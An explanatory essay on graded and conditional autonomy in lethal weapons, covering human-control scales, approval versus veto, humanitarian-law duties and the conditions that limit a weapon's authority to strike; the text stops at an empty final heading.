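# Graded and conditional autonomy in the selection of lethal targets

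## What does it mean to give a machine authority over targets?

Some weapons can find, classify and attack an object after a person has switched them on. Armed forces usually give such a weapon only part of the decision to strike, and they limit that part by place, time and type of target. Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about how large that part may be. They usually call these systems "autonomous weapons", while campaigners prefer "killer robots".

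The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against anti-ship missiles, shows how a machine's share of authority over targets can vary within a single weapon. In automatic mode, the gun's computer determines which object is a threat, opens fire and checks whether it has hit, all without human approval. In manual mode, the computer does the same work up to the point of firing and then recommends fire, but the system only tracks the target until the operator acts. The crew can therefore change who decides to shoot without changing the gun, radar or ammunition.

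### The steps of an attack

An attack is a chain of smaller tasks, and either a person or a machine can do each of them.

| Step | How a person can do it | How a machine can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Watch the horizon or a radar screen | Flag any echo above a set strength |
| Track | Plot successive positions | Compute course and speed from successive echoes |
| Classify | Look at a camera image and judge what it shows | Compare speed, shape or radio emissions with a stored pattern |
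| Select | Decide that this object is to be attacked | Apply a rule, such as taking the most urgent match first |
| Engage | Give the command to fire | Fire once the rule has picked the object |
| Assess | Look for damage | Check whether the track has broken up or vanished |

Armed forces divide the targeting process into slightly different steps. The US Navy's fact file on the Phalanx lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment, and describes the gun as the only deployed weapon of its kind that performs all of them autonomously. The division of work between operator and computer can also change in later versions of a weapon. RTX, the manufacturer, says in *Last line of defense* that a later version of the Phalanx added control stations where operators can track and identify a target by eye before the gun engages it, so a person can take over a step that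 the computer can also do.

Most of the dispute concerns two of the steps, selecting targets and attacking them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, calls these the "critical functions" in its expert meeting report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). A machine that detects and tracks targets but does not select or attack them does not kill anyone by itself.

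Selecting a target involves several tasks, which Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, traces in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, political guidance first determines which sets of targets may be attacked. Staff then locate candidates, test the intelligence on them, confirm that each is a lawful military objective, and rank them. Just before the strike, somebody must confirm that the object in view is the target on the list. Sari concludes that no weapon automates all of these tasks. Even where the machine picks the individual object, people have already chosen the category, described what a member of it looks like to the sensor, and set how close a match must be. The useful question about any weapon is which of these tasks people finish before they activate it and which they leave to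 the machine.

### Three categories of weapon

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by who makes the selection.

An **autonomous weapon**, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The department's previous definition, from 2012, used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, noted that the new text drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, reasonably concludes that the operator must still be human.

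A **semi-autonomous weapon** is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The machine may still find and identify candidates, show them to the operator, rank the targets the operator has chosen, time the shot and guide the munition to its target. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, so a model of tank does not count. A missile that an operator sends against a particular column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile sent to look for any tank of a certain type is autonomous, even if the two are identical inside.

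A **supervised autonomous weapon** (in the directive, "operator-supervised") is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon with a stop button does not meet this definition if unacceptable damage occurs before anyone can press the button.

Under these definitions, the Phalanx works as a semi-autonomous weapon in manual mode, provided the operator actually chooses the target. In automatic mode, it works as a supervised autonomous weapon if a crew is watching and can override it in time.

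The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon rests partly on intention. Some homing missiles are an awkward case because they lock on to a target only after launch, when nobody is choosing. The department counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that maximise the chance that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. A US working paper for the CCW GGE (2019), the expert group on autonomous weapons that meets in Geneva, describes a simple version, in which an operator identifies an enemy air-defence system and then fires a missile at it. The operator selects the target, and the missile's autonomous function carries out that selection. Because the classification depends on the crew's tactics as well as the missile, it cannot be determined by inspecting the missile alone.

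Soldiers and journalists often speak of a "loop" instead. With a person *in the loop*, the weapon cannot attack until that person chooses or approves the target. With a person *on the loop*, it attacks by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. With people *out of the loop*, it attacks and nobody can intervene. The phrases correspond roughly to semi-autonomous weapons, supervised autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons without supervision, although the directive's glossary contains none of them. They are handy but rather vague, since "in the loop" covers both an operator who studies a camera image for a minute and one who presses a key whenever a light comes on.

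### Grades and conditions

Before a ship's crew switches on an automated gun, they have to settle two separate matters, the machine's *grade of authority* and the *conditions* on that authority. The grade is how much of the strike decision the machine may make, from suggesting a target to attacking without approval. The conditions are limits that must hold for the authority to apply, such as an area, a period or a class of target.

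Suppose a captain lets a ship's gun fire automatically, but only at night and only at very fast objects approaching from the open sea. The next day the captain extends the permission to daylight hours, which loosens a condition but keeps the grade of autonomy the same. On the third day the ship enters a strait full of civilian traffic, and the captain lowers the grade by switching the gun to manual but leaves the conditions unchanged.

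A weapon with a lower grade of autonomy can be more dangerous than one with a higher grade. A gun that recommends targets all day beside a busy airport, to a tired operator who tends to agree with it, has many more chances to hit the wrong thing than a gun that fires by itself for ten minutes at supersonic objects over empty water.

Grades and conditions can also interact. Under the directive, designers must build weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. A weapon that fails this condition must either break off, which ends its authority, or obtain further input from an operator before it continues, which lowers its grade of autonomy.

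The United States (2020) asked the Geneva expert group whether worries about autonomous weapons are fundamentally about a type of weapon or about how people use it. Its example was a missile that can recognise, select and engage enemy tanks. The missile has the same abilities over an empty desert as over a town where some of the tracked vehicles are bulldozers. A rule based only on grades of autonomy would treat the two uses alike, which is a good reason to consider conditions separately.

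### What the machine looks for

A weapon that selects its own targets needs a description of them that its sensors can use. *Target profiles* (2019), by the British organisation Article 36, proposed the term *target profile* for the set of sensor readings or features that a weapon treats as a target, and suggested it as a basis for international rules. A target profile is always a proxy for what people care about. A naval gun can detect that something is approaching low and fast, but not whether it is hostile, so a friendly aircraft on the same path might also fit the profile. An attack on something that is not a lawful or intended target is called a *false engagement*.

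The older way to apply a profile is a *fixed sensor trigger*, which fires when a measurement meets a rule written by its designers. A landmine that explodes under a certain weight is the simplest example. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area searching for radars, is far more elaborate. According to Sari's Lieber Institute essay, operators can launch it without knowing where any target is. It compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, dives on a match, and aborts if the radar stops transmitting.

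A *trained recogniser* is software whose rule for classifying targets was fitted to example data instead of written by hand. Sari's example of a weapon with learned target descriptions is the SPICE-250, a guided bomb whose recognition mode learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and matches them with its camera images. Such software commonly gives each match a score, and people set a *confidence threshold*, the minimum score at which the weapon may act on a classification. Sari finds that people and the machine divide the work as they do with the Harpy, but that the machine does more of it. Whether it also matters that the rule was learned from examples is a technical, legal and moral question.

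A weapon can be autonomous without sophisticated software. The Phalanx went to sea in 1980, decades before modern image recognition, and in automatic mode it meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) explains that officials drafted the American definitions with existing weapons in mind, and that the definitions do not depend on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is. In a later submission to the UN, the United States also argued against any definition based on "levels" of autonomy or technical criteria, since new technology could make these obsolete. A grade of authority differs from such a level because it measures what people permit the machine to do, however sophisticated it is. A weapon with a trained recogniser is still only semi-autonomous if the recogniser just points out possible targets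 and an operator chooses among them.

### Three duties in the law of war

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Three of its duties matter most here.

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm to be expected from it is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
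- **Precautions in attack.** Attackers must do what is feasible to spare civilians. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, this includes doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and taking care over the choice of weapons and methods.

All three concern the particular thing under attack. Sari points out that mobile rocket launchers may well be military objectives as a class, but that this does not establish whether the vehicle in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. If the machine selects the target, it has to make that last check itself, and can only do so after activation.

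According to Sari, the ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Users would therefore have to be satisfied, when they activate a weapon, that every strike it might carry out will be lawful, which is why the ICRC wants strict limits on targets, area and duration. Sari replies that there is no specific object to verify yet at activation, and that a strict ban on delegation would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. His point about timing is hard to dispute, but it does not show that a match with a stored profile is adequate verification. Sari also accepts that the value judgements in proportionality are widely thought to be beyond current systems.

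### Why states have no single definition

In September 2026, states came closer than ever before to a common wording on lethal autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed on a non-binding text, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The text includes a description of lethal autonomous weapons. In the United Nations' automatic transcript, the chair of the treaty's expert group calls this description a "working characterization". Türkiye put on record its view that the description does not prejudge future understandings.

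Part of the difficulty is deciding which functions a machine must perform by itself for a weapon to count as a lethal autonomous weapon system. The GGE on LAWS dropped "identify" from the phrase "identify, select and engage" in May 2025, but the word was back in the December draft of its *Rolling text* (2025). Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the choice of functions as one of the most debated issues of the session it covers. If the definition requires a weapon to do all three things by itself, a state might keep a person nominally in charge of one of them and claim that the weapon falls outside the definition. To address this, Sari proposes returning to "select and engage" and reading selection broadly enough to include identification.

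Another difficulty is whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by what its owners intend it to do. The chair explained that the Geneva wording is based on capability, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. He also distinguished, much as the Americans do, between a particular formation that personnel have selected and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. But the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon uses the word "intended", so a missile that locks on after launch might be semi-autonomous under that definition and harder to classify under the Geneva wording.

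The definitions also differ in scope. The Geneva description covers "lethal" systems, while the American directive also applies to non-lethal force. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as selecting and engaging targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". A broad reading of this might include some mines, which the US Department of Defense excluded from its directive.

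Drafting a definition is also a political problem, because the definition would determine which weapons a future treaty covers. Governments that expect it to lead to a ban have reason to want it narrow if they oppose the ban and broad if they support it. Russia told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Austria wanted to start negotiating a protocol at once. In November 2026, the conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group is also to recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

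## How can the decision to strike be divided between a person and a machine?

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and computers decades before diplomats took up autonomous weapons. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. In the simplified form that later writers use, its ten levels are:

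1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
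10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The scale measures how a person and a computer share a single decision. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ almost only in what the person finds out afterwards. That information comes too late to affect the first target, but a crew that learns of a bad engagement at once can still prevent the next one.

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that the ten levels mainly describe choosing and acting, while computers also gather and interpret information. They therefore graded four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For example, switching the Phalanx gun from manual to automatic mode changes only the grade for selecting the decision.

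Separate grades also reveal influence that a single number hides. For example, a program might sift drone footage and suggest buildings to bomb, while staff plan each strike by hand. The program has no part in carrying out the attack, but it may have more influence over who dies than an automatic gun does.

### Five levels for weapons

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, adapted this research into a shorter scale in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). At the top of that scale, a person deliberates about the target. ICIP, a Catalan peace institute, gives a very similar list of five levels in *losing control of our humanity*. The last column below follows from the definitions.

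| Level | Who does what | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person considers and selects a target, and starts the attack | No attack |
| 2 | A program lists possible targets and a person chooses among them | No attack |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | No attack |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto | Attack |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a person | Attack |

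Level 1 requires a person to deliberate before firing, not just to pull the trigger. In Sharkey's example, a hurried observer mistakes a man firing a rifle for an enemy, when a quick look around might show that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. A soldier who fires at him on reflex has not deliberated, even though no computer took part.

The American line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons falls roughly between levels 3 and 4. Level 3 is close to the line because the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires an operator to have *selected* the target, and at level 3 the program selects it. The operator's approval can reasonably count as selection if the operator has enough information and time to refuse, but probably not otherwise.

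### Approval or veto

The most important choice on either scale is between approval, where the attack proceeds only if a person agrees, and veto, where it proceeds unless a person objects. Both give the same results when the operator is attentive and has plenty of time, but the results differ when the operator is late, distracted, dead or cut off from the weapon.

Suppose a weapon selects 100 objects, of which 95 are lawful targets and 5 are not. The operator judges every object correctly but fails to respond in time in one case out of five. If the weapon needs the operator's approval to attack, it attacks 76 of the lawful targets, misses 19 and makes no false engagements. If it attacks unless the operator vetoes, it attacks all 95 and makes one false engagement. If the objects are missiles heading for a crowded ship, letting 19 through would be a disaster, and the veto looks better. If they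 are lorries that the army could attack tomorrow, the false engagement is much harder to justify. Both sets of figures are optimistic, because real operators also misjudge, and automation bias inclines them to accept the machine's selections.

The choice between requiring an operator's approval and allowing a veto also determines what an enemy can achieve by jamming the link between operator and weapon. Jamming prevents a weapon that needs approval from attacking, but it lets nobody stop a weapon subject to a veto, unless the designers programmed the weapon to treat a lost link as a veto.

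Approvals also differ in how much they cover. An operator who approves single targets in a column of twelve military lorries makes twelve decisions and can leave out any vehicle that turns out to be an ambulance. An operator who approves the whole column makes one decision, and the munitions divide the vehicles among themselves. If a bus then joins the column, nobody has approved an attack on it, but a weapon that cannot distinguish a bus from a lorry may hit it. An operator who approves a whole mission, such as attacking any military lorry on a certain road before midnight, decides before seeing any of the vehicles.

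Approving a mission means approving a rule for picking targets, and how safe that is depends heavily on the limits set on area, time and target type. This approval need not be the last human decision, because a commander can also give an operator a veto over each attack.

### How much time is left for a person?

Some attacks happen too fast for the higher levels of human control. Suppose a ship's radar detects an object 15 km away, and the ship's defences take 30 seconds to identify and intercept it. An object flying at *v* metres per second would reach the ship in 15,000/*v* seconds, which leaves a person 15,000/*v* − 30 seconds to decide.

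| Speed | Time to arrival | Time left for a person | Levels still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 50 s | 20 s | 3, 4 and 5, perhaps 2 |
| 400 m/s | 37.5 s | 7.5 s | 4 and 5, perhaps 3 |
| 500 m/s | 30 s | 0 s | 5 |
| 680 m/s | 22 s | None, 8 s short | None |

An operator has 20 seconds to approve or veto an attack on a single object moving at 300 m/s. Choosing from a short list may also be feasible. Level 1 probably isn't, because a person would have to identify the target as well as deliberate. If four such objects arrive together, the operator has only five seconds for each, which creates pressure to approve the attacks as a group.

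At 680 m/s, the object reaches the ship in about 22 seconds, which leaves the crew no time to take part in the decision. Removing the crew from the decision, as level 5 does, does not save the ship either, because the machine alone needs 30 seconds.

In this example, the common argument that speed is a reason to give machines more authority applies only to a fairly narrow range of speeds. If an operator needs 10 seconds to approve an attack, there is time for approval at speeds up to 375 m/s. Between 375 and 500 m/s, the ship can defend itself only if the operator gets less time or none. Above 500 m/s, the ship needs an earlier warning or a faster interceptor, whoever makes the decision. Detecting the 680 m/s object at 34 km, for instance, would give the operator the full 20 seconds again.

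The calculation assumes that the person's time and the machine's time come one after the other. A veto can overlap with the interception if the crew can destroy its own interceptor in flight. If 20 of the 30 seconds are flight time, the crew can use those 20 seconds to change its mind, so level 4 is possible even at 500 m/s. A gun crew doesn't have this extra time because it can't call back its shells after firing.

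Human approval can be minimal with the American C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets, shells and mortar rounds. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) explains that an operator certifies the target but typically has only a short time before the gun fires. A former operator he quotes described the job as just pressing the button that authorises the weapon, and thought it was reaching the limits of human reaction time. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates in Geneva, Roff and Moyes argue that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense. If they are right, a weapon can be classed as level 3 but work much like one at level 5.

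### Different grades for different weapons

Weapons differ so much in the time available and the danger to civilians that a single required grade may not suit all of them. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, therefore propose setting the grade according to the weapon and its use. They start from three roles that they think a person must always fill.

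- **Fail-safe.** A person has to catch the machine's errors before they become unlawful attacks. Learned software can make strange mistakes that a human operator would easily notice.
- **Accountability.** A person has to be answerable for the attack. Convicting somebody of a war crime generally requires proof of intent, knowledge or recklessness. If a machine chose the target, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer may each be able to plead a limited part in the decision.
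- **Moral agency.** A person has to make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, because leaving these to a machine would offend human dignity.

Negotiators would then write "if–then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's task, the place where it operates and how it works. The "then" part sets the level of human control, using a slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale. The default is level 1 or 2, and any less human control needs an internationally agreed exception.

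Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest several exceptions. Level 3 may be enough for a planned attack on a military objective whose existence and location are already known, since people have in effect made the decision during planning. It may also be enough for unexpected targets in a well-structured setting, provided that a person confirms that no civilians are there. Level 4 may be acceptable for weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them, such as the Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS. Features that make a weapon less predictable, including loitering, learned decision-making and swarming, count in favour of levels 1 and 2 and rule out level 5.

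In what some critics call the Dutch or "wider loop" approach, commanders exercise the necessary control while planning the operation. These critics reject it because planning cannot settle much about targets that appear unexpectedly, and because it allows a weapon to act without human restraint after launch, even among civilians.

The case for the ship-defence exception probably depends more on what the gun normally shoots at, which is missiles and shells with nobody inside, than on what its supervisor can do. ICIP describes level 4 as a limited time to veto, which implies that the weapon waits, while Amoroso and Tamburrini describe it as supervision by someone who can override the weapon and abort the attack. A fast gun might meet the second description while giving its crew no realistic chance to save the first aircraft it wrongly selects. The crew can stop the gun from firing at a second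 one, but that is a much weaker fail-safe than "override" suggests.

### The case for one standard

Amoroso and Tamburrini both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics whose abbreviation, ICRAC, is easily confused with that of the Red Cross. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* set out conditions for meaningful control without distinguishing between types of weapon. Whoever orders an attack should:

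- have full awareness of the target area when starting the attack
- be able to notice and react to changes since planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate
- take an active mental part in the attack
- have enough time to think about the target, its importance and the likely incidental harm
- have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly

A uniform rule has practical advantages. It has no list of exceptions, so states cannot bargain to have their favourite weapons added to one. Crews do not have to work out which rule applies when a ship moves from open sea into a harbour. After an attack, outsiders have only one set of conditions to check, whereas under a graded rule they would struggle to establish whether a gun was at level 3 or level 4.

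But the strict version's conditions, read literally, would seem to prohibit much automatic missile defence, which is why Amoroso and Tamburrini consider uniform rules of this kind too restrictive. In the invented example, an operator facing an object moving at 300 m/s has 20 seconds to consider its nature, the importance of attacking it and the incidental harm. At 400 m/s, the operator has 7.5 seconds.

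DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, also wants a single standard, but a far looser one. It would apply to the whole American targeting process, from developing targets to attacking them. Human control of that process would generally count as meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". Three of the four earlier definitions he compares require an ability to intervene, but he drops this requirement because he considers it too narrow and contrary to what states already do. He likens his standard to the "reasonable person" in negligence law, a deliberately vague test that courts apply to very different situations.

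A standard this flexible would in practice demand different things of different weapons, much as Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules would. The main difference is that their proposal has states negotiate the exceptions in advance, whereas DiNapoli's leaves each armed force to interpret the standard case by case, at least until others challenge it. DiNapoli also thinks that the US Department of Defense already applies such a standard in effect, though in a disjointed way. If he is right, the standard may still help prevent backsliding, but it is unlikely to change much, because the department it is mainly aimed at already follows it.

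### Control outside the loop

A broader objection is that loop terms, and to some extent the scales, focus on a person's position relative to the final decision, which may reveal little about who controls the weapon.

One problem is that whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop depends on which task the loop covers. DiNapoli uses the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop for driving the car but only on the loop for keeping a safe distance. The same ambiguity arises when a fighter pilot sends an uncrewed aircraft to carry out a task. DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who only gives the initial order to be out of the loop.

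*Humanwashing* (2026) traces part of the confusion to the engineering literature. An early diagram by Sheridan and colleagues shows a loop of control, in which sensors and actuators are connected so that a person can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine. When psychologists in the 1990s wrote about the poor performance of people who were "out of the loop", they mainly meant a loop of information, in which the person knows what is happening. Someone watching a screen can be fully in the loop of information and still have no way to stop anything.

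The terms are also too vague. DiNapoli observes that an operator who is not paying attention can still be "in the loop". Sharkey's levels 3 to 5 have the same weakness, because level 3 includes both careful and careless approvers.

Focusing on the operator can also hide decisions that other people made earlier. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The Navy's first report blamed the crew, but the US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The designers had shaped what the sailors in the loop could see and do. DiNapoli adds that the Navy charged the captain and a petty officer, while nobody responsible for the technology had faced any known consequences.

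Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, makes a similar argument about air strikes, using a case from Merel Ekelhof. A pilot flies at night, through cloud and heavy rain, to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided munitions. Other people have already identified the target, estimated the civilian harm and chosen the weapons. The pilot cannot see the compound and relies on onboard systems to confirm it. The computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot agrees, and the bombs guide themselves. Umbrello argues that the pilot's control is not very meaningful, and that the armed force as an organisation exercises most of the meaningful control. A scale applied only to the cockpit would record the pilot's approval but not the organisation's role.

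He adds that design is a second source of control, because engineers can build a system so that its behaviour tracks people's reasons for using it. In some cases, a more autonomous machine might track those reasons better than a person at the controls. He concludes that "full" autonomy is not the problem it appears to be if the organisation using it plans its operations and designs its machines well.

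DiNapoli (2026) describes people exercising control as designers and testers, as operators, and as supervisors, and argues that less involvement in one role calls for more in another. He considers the C-RAM to be under human control even when it fires automatically, because it applies judgements that software engineers made in advance.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command". It draws on mission command, a military practice in which a commander states the purpose, limits and desired result of an operation and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. A machine would likewise act within the commander's intent. The paper argues that continuous control depends on communication links that an enemy can disrupt, and that it gives up the speed that makes autonomous machines attractive to armed forces.

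The comparison with human subordinates has gaps, and Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge some of them. Their table of command principles, based on earlier work, marks mutual trust as not applicable to machines, and commander's intent and disciplined initiative as "yes and no". These gaps are serious because trust and the ability to interpret an order sensibly when circumstances change are much of what makes it reasonable to delegate to a junior officer.

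Critics also doubt that people can exercise all the control in advance. DiNapoli reports that the ICRC is unsure whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control while the weapon is selecting and attacking targets. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) notes growing agreement that people can exercise some judgement before deployment, which leaves room for autonomous weapons. But it argues that the chain of decisions leading to a strike must retain a minimum of human agency, whether states speak of judgement or control.

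Designers, planners and commanders exercise real control, as the critics of the loop rightly say, but this does not mean that their control can always replace an operator's. A tester can establish how often a weapon confuses buses with lorries, and a planner can choose a road that buses seldom use, but neither can know whether a bus will turn onto that road ten minutes after launch. DiNapoli's trade between earlier and later control is therefore most convincing for a gun that fires for a few seconds over empty sea, and much less convincing for a weapon that searches for hours in a place where people come and go.

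## What conditions can limit or withdraw the machine's authority?

Planners cannot foresee everything a weapon will meet, so it needs limits that still apply after launch. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, sorts such limits into controls on the weapon's settings, controls on its surroundings, and controls through the people who operate it. Armed forces can often use any of the three for the same goal. To protect traffic on a nearby main road, for example, engineers can program a boundary that the weapon may not cross, soldiers can close the road, or an operator can watch the weapon and switch it off if it comes too close.

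This scheme helps a planner decide where to put a control. To work out whether a weapon may fire at a given moment, it is more useful to list what must be true about the target, the setting, the weapon's state and the number of attacks so far.

### The target

Limits on the type of target are meant to keep the weapon away from civilians and everything else the law protects. They work best for objects that are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a user may sometimes reasonably assume, at activation, that every such object matching the target profile will be a lawful target and will remain one. A bridge, by contrast, is a military objective only while it contributes to military action, and it looks the same whether or not it does.

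Restricting a weapon to a narrow target type can protect a lot of other traffic. The Mark 60 CAPTOR, an American mine of the Cold War, lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo at them. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, notes that the mine did not activate for surface ships. This spared merchant shipping, but limiting targets to submarines does not by itself distinguish an enemy submarine from a neutral one.

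People are much harder to cover with a target profile, because a soldier can surrender or fall wounded within seconds, and a civilian can join the fighting or leave it. Boulanin and colleagues therefore think that weapons used against people probably always need a human supervisor, or even a human decision on each target. They also report the ethical objection that such weapons reduce people to data points and leave no room for mercy. Until 2023, the Department of Defense's directive allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but not to select people as targets.

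An "objects only" rule protects fewer people than it seems to, because most vehicles and many buildings have people inside. If a weapon mistakes a bus for an army lorry, the rule does not protect the passengers.

Target limits also tend to loosen when a mission requires it. Deveraux suggests that policy could forbid autonomous attacks on people and on wheeled military vehicles that resemble civilian ones. But in one of his scenarios, munitions circle over an enemy supply route and may attack any group of three or more vehicles, or any bulk fuel carrier. Three civilian lorries or a civilian fuel tanker would meet that condition. He confines the munitions to a route that enemy forces must use, so the choice of location provides almost all the protection for civilians.

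Planners can also give the weapon a list of things it must never attack, such as schools and hospitals. These lists are useful for buildings, but they go out of date when a hospital moves into a sports hall, and they can't give the position of an ambulance.

### The setting

Limits on area and duration keep the weapon within the situation its planners studied. The risk of meeting something unexpected grows with both. Suppose one civilian vehicle an hour passes through each 10 km² of a district. On average, a weapon that searches 10 km² for half an hour will come across 0.5 civilian vehicles, and one that searches 40 km² for two hours will come across eight.

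The risk of unintended engagements seems to have kept at least one American weapon out of service. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition was a small munition that searched an area for vehicles and attacked those it recognised. Deveraux cites Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who wrote that it passed its tests but officials thought the risk too high, especially as the search area or the mission grew. Cost may also have mattered, since Deveraux blames poor value for money for the failure of this generation of weapons in general.

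A time limit protects only against changes that happen after it expires. If the weapon is allowed to search for an hour and a family drives into the area after five minutes, the limit does not protect them.

The most direct condition on the setting is that no civilians are present, but it is also the hardest to verify. At sea and in the air, armed forces can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft to stay out. On land, they can use fences, signs and loudspeakers. The record with landmines is discouraging. Boulanin and colleagues judge that signs and fences ultimately failed to reduce the danger to civilians, and a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. A weapon that shuts down after an hour should do better than a mine that remains active for decades after its fence is gone, but it also depends on people seeing the warning, understanding it and having somewhere else to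 go.

### The weapon's own state

A weapon may also lose its authority because something is wrong with it. Designers can make that authority depend on a minimum confidence score, working sensors, a reliable position and an open link to the operator. These conditions are needed because weapons can fail for many reasons. The American directive's list of possible causes, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, includes coding errors, degraded communications, jamming, decoys, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and enemy infiltration of the supply chain.

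Each of these checks has a blind spot.

- A confidence threshold blocks doubtful classifications, but it does not block a mistake that the recogniser makes with a high score. How high to set it depends partly on how common civilian objects are in the area.
- A sensor test can detect a dead camera. It is less likely to detect a working camera pointed at a decoy.
- A position check fails if an enemy spoofs the navigation signal, and the weapon may then treat a village as part of its permitted area.
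- A link check shows that the radio works, not that anybody is watching the screen.

A link can also be too slow for an operator to stop an attack. Boulanin and colleagues put the lag between an operator's decision and the weapon's response at anything from milliseconds to minutes. A link with a one-minute lag may count as open, but an operator cannot use it to cancel an attack that is ten seconds away.

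### The number of attacks

A limit on the number of engagements caps the damage from a repeated mistake and gives people a chance to look at the results before they allow more engagements. If a recogniser mistakes a certain model of farm vehicle for a rocket launcher, it will probably do so every time the light and angle are similar.

A single-use munition can attack only once, but 50 sent out together can make the same error 50 times unless a cap also covers the group. A cap doesn't prevent the first false engagement. It also doesn't limit the size of each explosion, so Boulanin and colleagues expect users to know the type of munition as well as the number.

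### How conditions combine

Designers normally require all the conditions to be met at once. The weapon may attack only if the object fits the target profile and lies inside the permitted area, the time has not run out, the score is high enough, the sensors and the link are working, and the weapon has attacks left.

A long list of conditions like this gives less protection than it appears to, because most of them guard against different things, and a weak check may be the only one against a particular harm. Suppose a recogniser mistakes one bus in 20 for a military lorry. Even if the area and time checks work perfectly, a bus inside the area before the deadline still has a one in 20 chance of passing every check.

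Adding a second recogniser that mistakes one bus in 10 for a lorry would cut the risk from one in 20 to one in 200 if the two made their errors independently. But if both use the same camera, and dust on the lens makes the same buses look like lorries to both, the risk could stay at one in 20.

Extra conditions also block lawful attacks. If each of five conditions wrongly blocks 5% of lawful attacks, and the errors are independent, together they will block about 23%. Crews who lose that many lawful attacks will want to loosen a condition, and they may well start with whichever is easiest to change.

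Boulanin and colleagues tried different combinations of controls in a workshop, using invented but realistic missions on land, at sea and in the air. They found that no single combination is likely to suit every case, and that planners can make up for a weak control by tightening others. If jamming is likely, for example, supervision is unreliable, so the weapon needs narrower target types and a stronger fail-safe. Planners have to make these trade-offs before launch. Once the weapon is searching, being well inside the area does not make up for a poor view of the target.

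### When the weapon cannot check a condition

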